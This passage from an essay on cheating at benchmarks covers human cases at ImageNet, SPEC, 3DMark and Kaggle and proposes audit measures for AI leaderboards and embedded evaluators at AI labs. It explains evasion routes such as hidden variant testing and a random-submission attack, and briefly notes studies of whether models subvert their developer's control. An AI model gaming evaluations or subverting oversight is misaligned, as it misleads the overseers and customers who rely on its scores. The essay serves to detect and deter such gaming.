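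The Chinese company Baidu claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). In a second notice, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. ImageNet's rule allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 in five days in March.

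The organisers saw two advantages in this. The team could pick the best of many similar programs, and it could use the test results to decide what to work on next. The first advantage is fairly easy to estimate. With 100,000 photographs, the standard error of Baidu's error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.046 \times 0.954}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.066 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the team had submitted 200 equally good programs with independent noise, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But all the programs were tested on the same photographs, so their noise was largely shared. With a correlation of 0.9, the gain shrinks to about 0.06 points, so luck in picking the winner probably doesn't explain the lead. The second advantage could have been larger, but its size can't be calculated from the number of submissions.

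The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May and contacted the team on 17 May. On 19 May they told the research community that one group had broken the rule, but did not name the group. They named Baidu on 2 June and published the team's apology below their own account of the incident.

The organisers "requested" that Baidu stay away for 12 months, though people often describe the penalty as a one-year ban. They also told the team that its results weren't directly comparable with other people's. They declined to review the results, saying they had to stay neutral.

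*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes the team's leader, Ren Wu, as arguing that the limit applied to each person and not to the whole team. The wording of the rule allows this reading. In an internal letter, Baidu (2015) described the group as having five members. If Wu was right, they could have made about 240 submissions between them in that period, but only ten in a week, so the 40 in March would still have broken the limit. Five people also had no obvious need for 30 accounts. Baidu's own inquiry found that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

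The 2015 contest had clearer rules. Each team could enter results from up to five algorithms, and changing an algorithm's parameters didn't make it a new one (ImageNet, 2015). The organisers credited this approach to an older contest, so it may not have been a response to Baidu.

### A compiler that favoured one program

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation whose members include computer makers. Its CPU 2017 benchmark measures how fast a computer runs a set of programs. Testers choose their own compiler, the software that turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor, so a compiler maker can tailor its product to the test. SPEC's rules (2020) require that any such optimisation also speed up a class of programs beyond the benchmark. SPEC concedes that the line between legitimate and tailored optimisations can be hard to draw.

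In early 2024, SPEC added a warning to over 2,500 results for Intel processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, or over 2,600, according to Tom's Hardware. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to speed up one program, an XML converter. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the finding to an internal audit.

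SPEC declared the results invalid, according to TechSpot and others, but left the scores online. Its page for a Dell server tested in December 2022 still shows the two overall scores of 413 and 427 (SPEC, 2022). The later ruling appears below them, with a note that SPEC keeps the result "for historical reference" and will publish no more results that use the optimisation.

That is milder than the usual treatment under SPEC's procedures, which is to replace all the figures in a rule-breaking result with "NC", for non-compliant, and add a header with the reasons (SPEC, 2024). SPEC doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Dell and other computer makers had run a compiler supplied by Intel and may not have known what it did, although SPEC holds testers responsible for their results.

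The overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs, which limits how much a trick in one of them can gain. If a compiler makes one program 60% faster, the overall score rises by a factor of

$$1.6^{1/10} \approx 1.05$$

or about 5%. ServeTheHome put Intel's gain in single-digit percentages. It also compared two servers with nearly identical processor cores. The newer, faster one, tested with a compiler that lacked the optimisation, won on nine programs and lost on the XML one. This is the same kind of evidence as a model that does unusually well on a single benchmark, but it's easier to interpret because the two processors were so similar.

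Intel had dropped the optimisation from a newer compiler by the time the warnings appeared. ServeTheHome suspected that someone had discovered the problem well before SPEC told the public. If so, some customers were comparing servers by scores that SPEC already had reason to doubt. SPEC retired the benchmark on 17 November 2026 and replaced it with CPU 2026.

### Phones in benchmark mode

3DMark is an app that measures how well a phone handles demanding graphics. Its maker, UL, requires a phone to treat the app like any other. Manufacturers may offer a faster mode, but it must be off by default.

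In September 2018, the technology site AnandTech reported that several Huawei phones were producing misleading benchmark scores. UL (2018) ran the public 3DMark app on three of the models and compared it with a private version that manufacturers couldn't get. Scores were up to 47% higher on the public app even though the tests were identical, so the phones were evidently switching to a faster mode when they detected 3DMark by name. UL removed the three models from its rankings, and also removed a fourth based on AnandTech's testing alone.

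A day later, UL (2018) and Huawei issued a joint statement. Huawei promised to let users turn on the faster mode, and UL promised to restore the scores once all Huawei users could do so. That condition gave Huawei a reason to fix the problem quickly. UL also praised Huawei's "positive decision", which was rather generous given that it had just caught the company manipulating its benchmark.

The same trick reappeared in 2026. After a YouTuber pointed out unusual results, UL tested two REDMAGIC gaming phones and found scores up to 24% higher on the public app than on a renamed private copy. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) announced their removal on 9 April. REDMAGIC told Android Authority that users should decide how to balance power and heat, and that its benchmarks show what the hardware can do with those features fully on. That is a fair point, since the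 phones did reach those speeds, but UL found that the faster mode came on by default during the test and couldn't find a way to turn it off. UL also measured surface temperatures above 50°C, and REDMAGIC had advised against using its similar "Diablo" mode for long periods.

UL's comparison is stronger than most tests for manipulated AI scores because renaming an app doesn't make it harder, whereas rewriting a benchmark can. AI evaluators could run a similar test by repeatedly sending the same questions from their official account and from ordinary customers' accounts. This would catch a provider that treats the evaluator's requests differently, but not one that trained its model on the questions.

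### A hidden answer key on Kaggle

Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, hosts contests in which teams build models to make predictions from data. In one, for the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my, teams predicted how quickly pets would find a home. A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000.

Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my use the winning models. He found encoded answers from the test data in BestPetting's code, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. The team had hidden them under layers of functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict". It used the right answer for only one pet in ten so that its score would look realistic. Minixhofer calculated that without the cheat, the team would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

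Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which doesn't fit the rest of the story, because correcting a tenth of the answers should lift a score of 0.43 to only about 0.49. If the real score was closer to 0.49, the organisers may have had little reason to suspect cheating, and someone had to read the code to discover it.

In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its highest-ranked competitors, because he seemed mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised and said he would return the prize money. Of all these cases, this one has the clearest evidence of intent in the entry itself, because the stolen answers were deliberately disguised.

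Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code. The contest required an open-source licence, but this didn't oblige anyone to put the code online. If the winners had published their code, hundreds of competitors could have found the hidden answers in the first week. An AI lab is much less likely to agree to publish, because its models are its main product.

### What operators can and can't do

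Benchmark operators can remove a score, refuse new entries and tell the public what happened. They can also act quickly: UL removed Huawei's phones within days of AnandTech's report, whereas the Skënderbeu case took nearly four years. But operators can seldom demand a suspect's phone, as a tennis investigator can, or subpoena messages, as a prosecutor can. The public learned who had ordered the extra ImageNet submissions because Baidu investigated its own staff.

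SPEC is the benchmark operator most like a sports federation, because everyone who uses its benchmark accepts a licence. The licence also covers scores that a company publishes itself, such as in a press release. Any SPEC member can ask for the full record of the run behind a score, and the company has 10 working days to supply it. SPEC can also require a new test. If anyone can download an AI benchmark without conditions, its operator cannot require a lab that runs it in private to supply records or repeat the test.

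SPEC has an appeal procedure too. If a committee votes to reject a submission, the company can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board. But the member companies, many of which compete with each other, elect both bodies. Rivals know the tricks and have good reason to look for them, so they make better investigators than judges. A sports club, by contrast, can take its case to arbitrators outside its federation.

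Arena's powers over a provider are mostly limited to correcting the leaderboard. Even a model removed for differing from the tested version can return after a new evaluation. In its April 2026 policy, Arena doesn't specify who decides whether the two versions differ, what evidence they need or how a provider can contest the decision. It only invites feedback by email or on GitHub. In the Llama 4 dispute, Arena likewise corrected the record without announcing a penalty for Meta.

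Arena also sells evaluations to the labs it would have to discipline, so a lenient decision could look like a favour to a customer, and a harsh one could look like pressure on a lab that isn't a customer. Arena could reduce both suspicions by having someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

### The cost of a false accusation

Pleskov lost his job at the software company H2O.ai as well as his place on Kaggle. Kaggle had no control over whether he kept his job, and an innocent person might also lose theirs after being accused. If the accused is a lab, customers and investors may leave before anyone has checked the evidence.

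Suppose a correct accusation does an amount of good B, and a false one does an amount of harm H. If p is the probability that the accused is guilty, an accusation does more good than harm on average only if

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should be at least 90% sure of manipulation before accusing a provider. Retesting a model by collecting more votes does very little harm to an honest provider, so it requires less certainty. If an unnecessary retest does a tenth as much harm as a needed one does good, a probability of about 9% is enough to justify retesting.

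This matters for the test that looks for a drop in fresh votes, because only about 40% of its alerts were correct in the earlier example of 100 launches. An alert is therefore ample reason for a retest, but far too weak to support an accusation.

An operator also needs a rule that settles the obvious disputes in advance. ImageNet's submission limit should have applied explicitly to teams, including all their accounts. The contest site DrivenData warns entrants that any attempt to get around its submission limits will lead to disqualification. Kaggle faced a dispute of this kind when it disqualified the first-placed entry in its $1 million deepfake detection contest. In *Kaggle DFDC Failure*, a forum user complained that the rules were so ambiguous that no reasonable person could follow them. One angry post doesn't show that Kaggle was wrong, but a clear rule would have made its decision easier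 to defend.

Before naming anyone, the operator should show the accused its evidence and reproduce the finding itself. ImageNet gave Baidu a good opportunity to respond, contacting it before the first public notice and withholding its name for another two weeks. UL should have tested the fourth Huawei phone it removed, though AnandTech's results and UL's own tests of the other three made a mistake unlikely.

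Benchmark operators should publish the reasons for their decision and let the company show that it has fixed the problem. If a result is non-compliant, SPEC lets the company add an approved explanation of how it fixed the problem, such as by running a new test on the same machine. Arena gave no reason for recalculating Claude Fable 5's scores in July 2026, so readers couldn't tell whether this was a routine correction or a response to something the provider had done.

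Operators also have to decide what to do with the original score. If SPEC leaves a score on the page beside a warning, researchers can still study it, but an advertiser can copy it without the warning. UL's removal of the score prevents that but also hides the size of the problem from later readers. An AI leaderboard could take the score out of the ranking and keep it in a public archive with the reason for its removal.

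## What records and access would make hidden testing visible?

A published score doesn't show how many hidden tries a lab made, so an evaluator needs records to find out. Arena already has these records for its own leaderboard because it runs every test there. For a static benchmark with public questions, the only records are usually on the lab's own computers.

Yang and Chen treat all their verdicts as conditional, however large the lead, because none of the public leaderboards they audited has a complete log of private candidates.

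### Registering tests in advance

With a registry, a provider would file an entry before each test, naming the model version, the benchmark, the number of questions or votes, and the launch the model is a candidate for. The evaluator would then add the result, good or bad. Readers could see whether a score came from one try or from 27.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to start declaring their main outcome in advance. Heart trials also changed in other ways over the same period, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers could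 no longer pick the best-looking outcome afterwards.

Compliance has been much worse where nobody enforced the rules. US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of completion, but the regulator hadn't fined anyone when Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 such trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. They found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

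An AI registry would be easier to evade than a drug trial registry. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so it's hard to run one in secret, but a lab can run a benchmark in an afternoon on its own computers. It could test 27 variants, register only the best one, and then test it again as if for the first time. That variant would mostly repeat its lucky score if the questions were the same, but not if the evaluator used questions the lab had never seen. A registry is therefore worth little for a public set of questions, but Arena could start one now from its own logs.

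### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish all scores permanently, including those of private variants, and to stop providers from retracting any. Readers could then estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. If σ is the noise in one score and s is the standard deviation of all the variants' scores, a reasonable correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average} + \left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)(\text{score} - \text{average})$$

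Suppose five variants score 1,380, 1,392, 1,401, 1,407 and 1,420 after 3,000 votes each. Their average is 1,400, their standard deviation s is about 15, and the standard error σ of each score is about 6.3, so the correction lowers the top score to about 1,416. Five variants give only a rough estimate of s, but a reader who sees only the 1,420 can't make any correction.

Arena answered that private testing is a way to find the best models, that it has always published results only for models the public can use, and that selection bias fades as new votes arrive. Labs would probably add that published scores could reveal their plans to rivals, or that journalists might report a failed experiment as if it were a product.

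Singh and colleagues see "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting a few favoured providers choose which results to disclose. Arena has a good reason to keep unreleased models out of its ranking, since nobody can use them, but that reason doesn't apply to an archive of their scores. Arena already gives each anonymous model its own label, so on the day a provider launches a model, it could publish the labels, dates, vote counts and scores of all the variants the provider tested for that launch. Rivals would learn how many variants there were, but not what the provider had changed.

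A provider could avoid the archive by testing 27 variants on its own customers and submitting only the winner to Arena. This would barely distort the winner's score, because Arena would count only new votes, not the customer votes that may have favored the winner by luck. A partner company could do more harm by submitting some of the variants to Arena under its own name. The winner's score would then include the lucky votes that helped it win, and the archive would list the losing variants under the wrong provider.

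### Caps and declarations

Singh and colleagues also propose a public limit on how many variants a provider can test at the same time, for example three, partly to stop large labs from collecting so much of the community's data. But this wouldn't limit the total number of variants tested. If each test took a week, a lab could test 27 variants in nine weeks and use each week's results to design the next three. Singh and colleagues therefore want the limit combined with disclosure of all the scores.

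A cap per launch would be stricter, but Arena would have to decide what counts as a launch. A lab that releases a small, a medium and a large model on the same day has a fair claim to more than three tests.

Asking providers to declare how many candidates they tested is the simplest proposal, since it adds only one line to the submission form. If the models are equally good, a lead of 2.47 standard errors, like that of the first-place model in Yang and Chen's Arena data, has about a 0.7% chance of appearing in a single try. Multiplying that figure by the number of candidates gives a cautious upper limit on the chance that any of them would show such a lead. The limit stays below 5% for up to seven candidates. If the provider declared three, readers could accept the lead as evidence, but if it declared twenty, they should want more votes.

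It isn't obvious what to count, though, because training a model produces many intermediate versions. Arena also lets the provider choose a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, so one model with five different prompts is arguably five variants. A workable rule would be to count every version whose evaluation score the provider saw before making its choice.

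A provider could lie about the number. Arena could check it against its own log, but an operator of a public static benchmark would have nothing to check it against. A written declaration would still help the operator, because a false declaration, unlike silence, is a clear breach that a former employee or a court could later expose.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can calculate it, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. A provider could publish the hash of a model's trained parameters before a test without revealing the model, because in practice nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. An auditor with access to the served model could later check whether it was the same one.

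Wohnig and colleagues would hold evaluators to a similar promise. In their proposed system, PeerBench, the people who write a test publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand. The models run in a sealed environment that keeps a signed log, and the organisers later reveal a random sample of the test for others to check. Suppose someone secretly changed ten answers and the organisers revealed a fifth of the questions. The chance that the sample would miss all ten changes is

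$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

The system would be expensive to run. The organisers would need a steady supply of good secret questions, because they would retire some after every round and never reuse a question once it's public. They would also need secure computers, and a lab with a closed model might refuse to let the model run on someone else's computers.

Commitments also can't prove that a provider's record is complete, and more cryptography won't close this gap. A provider could publish 27 hashes and reveal only the model that won, because a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to edit afterwards, for tamper-proof leaderboards. But if a provider never enters a test in the ledger, nobody can see that it's missing. To close the gap, the evaluator would have to number the commitments,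 accept scores only for models on the list, and publish a result for every one of them.

### Making extra tries less useful

An evaluator that bases the final score only on data collected after the provider's choice doesn't need to know about the earlier tries. Kaggle similarly splits the secret test data in its contests, showing scores on one part during the contest and ranking the teams on the other part afterwards. In one contest on judging photographs, 3,600 items counted towards the public scores and 8,400 towards the final ranking.

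The main drawbacks are delay and the need for new data. Arena would need a few thousand new votes before it could publish a final score, and a static benchmark would need questions that nobody had used to choose between models. A provider could also release a slightly changed model every month and advertise whichever got the best final score, but those launches would be public, so anyone could count them.

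*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the scores that participants see during a competition. Its algorithm compares each new submission's score with the best score it has shown so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score.

| Submission | Measured score | Must exceed | Ladder shows | Ordinary leaderboard's best score |
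|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | No minimum | 71 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 71.8 | 72 | 71 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 72.6 | 72 | 73 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 73.9 | 74 | 73 | 73.9 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 74 | 73 | 73.9 |

The provider gets the same reply to its fourth and fifth submissions, although one scored 1.7 points higher than the other. It therefore can't use small differences, many of which are due to luck, to decide what to try next. But the fourth submission may really have been better than the third, and the provider gets no credit for it. The rounding can also help a provider, as it does with the third submission.

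Blum and Hardt compare the worst-case errors of the two kinds of leaderboard. With n test items and k submissions, and leaving out constant factors, these grow as

$$\text{ordinary: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 items, increasing submissions from 10 to 1,000 makes the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large but the Ladder's only about 13% larger. The Ladder's guarantee is loose, however. For 1,000 submissions, its formula gives an error bound of about 16 percentage points, which would be useless on most leaderboards.

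In practice, the Ladder does much better than that. Blum and Hardt tested it with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. Each set kept did slightly better than 50% by chance, and the vote combines these small gains. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions should produce an apparent accuracy of about 61%, although the attacker would still get only half of any new questions right. In the experiment, the attack badly inflated the score on the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error was no larger than that expected from the luckiest single random submission, or about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions.

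Blum and Hardt also reran the photograph contest with the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The Ladder evidently doesn't spoil an honest contest, but this one had little inflation, so the rerun doesn't show whether the Ladder prevents it. Both experiments used a version that sets its own margin, requiring a new submission to win by at least one standard error of the difference. An equally good submission would still do that about 15% of the time.

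The usual way to get around the Ladder is to open more accounts, as the Baidu team did on ImageNet, because each account has its own ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter alternative with one ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of each team, so extra accounts don't help.

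A randomised version, described in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), has a better guarantee. Halving the worst-case error takes about eight times as many test items with the original, but fewer than six times as many with the randomised version. No version helps if the lab has the answers and can score its models itself.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders need access inside a lab to learn about tests it runs on its own computers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives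 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, states that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it didn't remove anything.

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the planned studies but says they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

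Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an audit of its benchmark scores. METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risks, and OpenAI says its programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's control over them. METR's broad access at Anthropic may well include benchmark logs, but checking them isn't part of its announced work.

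The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* come closest to what a benchmark auditor would need. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. But their task is to study OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request.

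The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would seriously hinder an audit of hidden testing, because the losing variants are usually never released. An auditor who found 26 of them might not be allowed to publish their scores. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's redactions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

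In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

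A lab would have a weaker case for hiding how many variants it had tested, since a rival would learn very little about how to build a model from "27 candidates, chosen on 3 March". For evaluators to check that number, an agreement would have to include the log of every run on the benchmarks the lab cites at launch, with dates and model versions. The evaluators could compare the log with records of computing jobs and ask engineers how they chose among the variants. A determined lab could still run tests through an outside contractor, but it would have to hide them from people working in its own offices.

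### Who pays the monitor?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that it concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to afford to lose any single project.

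Even a well-funded evaluator needs the lab's permission to get access. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees may take part, and the details of a longer assessment planned for 2027 aren't settled. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

Arena has a more direct conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations to labs it ranks. If one lab accounted for a tenth of its $100 million in annualized revenue, a quarrel over that lab's hidden variants could cost Arena $10 million a year. Publishing all private scores could also make the service less attractive to labs that value secrecy. There's no evidence that the conflict has influenced Arena's rules, but outsiders can't rule it out while the contracts and testing logs are both private.

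OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems was a bigger concern than its funding of the benchmark. If Epoch AI had kept the problems to itself, OpenAI would not have needed to promise not to train on them. A lab can reasonably pay for a difficult benchmark if the evaluator discloses the funding from the start and keeps a set of questions that the lab never sees.

Sportradar also does business with the bookmakers whose markets it monitors, but bookmakers lose money to match-fixers, so they have a reason to pay for a system that detects fixing. A lab that pays for an evaluation of its own model gains nothing if the evaluator finds that the lab inflated the score. Its rivals and the customers who rely on the ranking would gain, but they aren't paying for that evaluation.

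Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any single lab. Each lab could pay a fee per launch into a common fund, and a board without lab employees could choose the auditors. A lab then couldn't replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. Labs as a group would still prefer cheap and lenient audits, so part of the money should come from governments, large corporate customers and others who need accurate scores.
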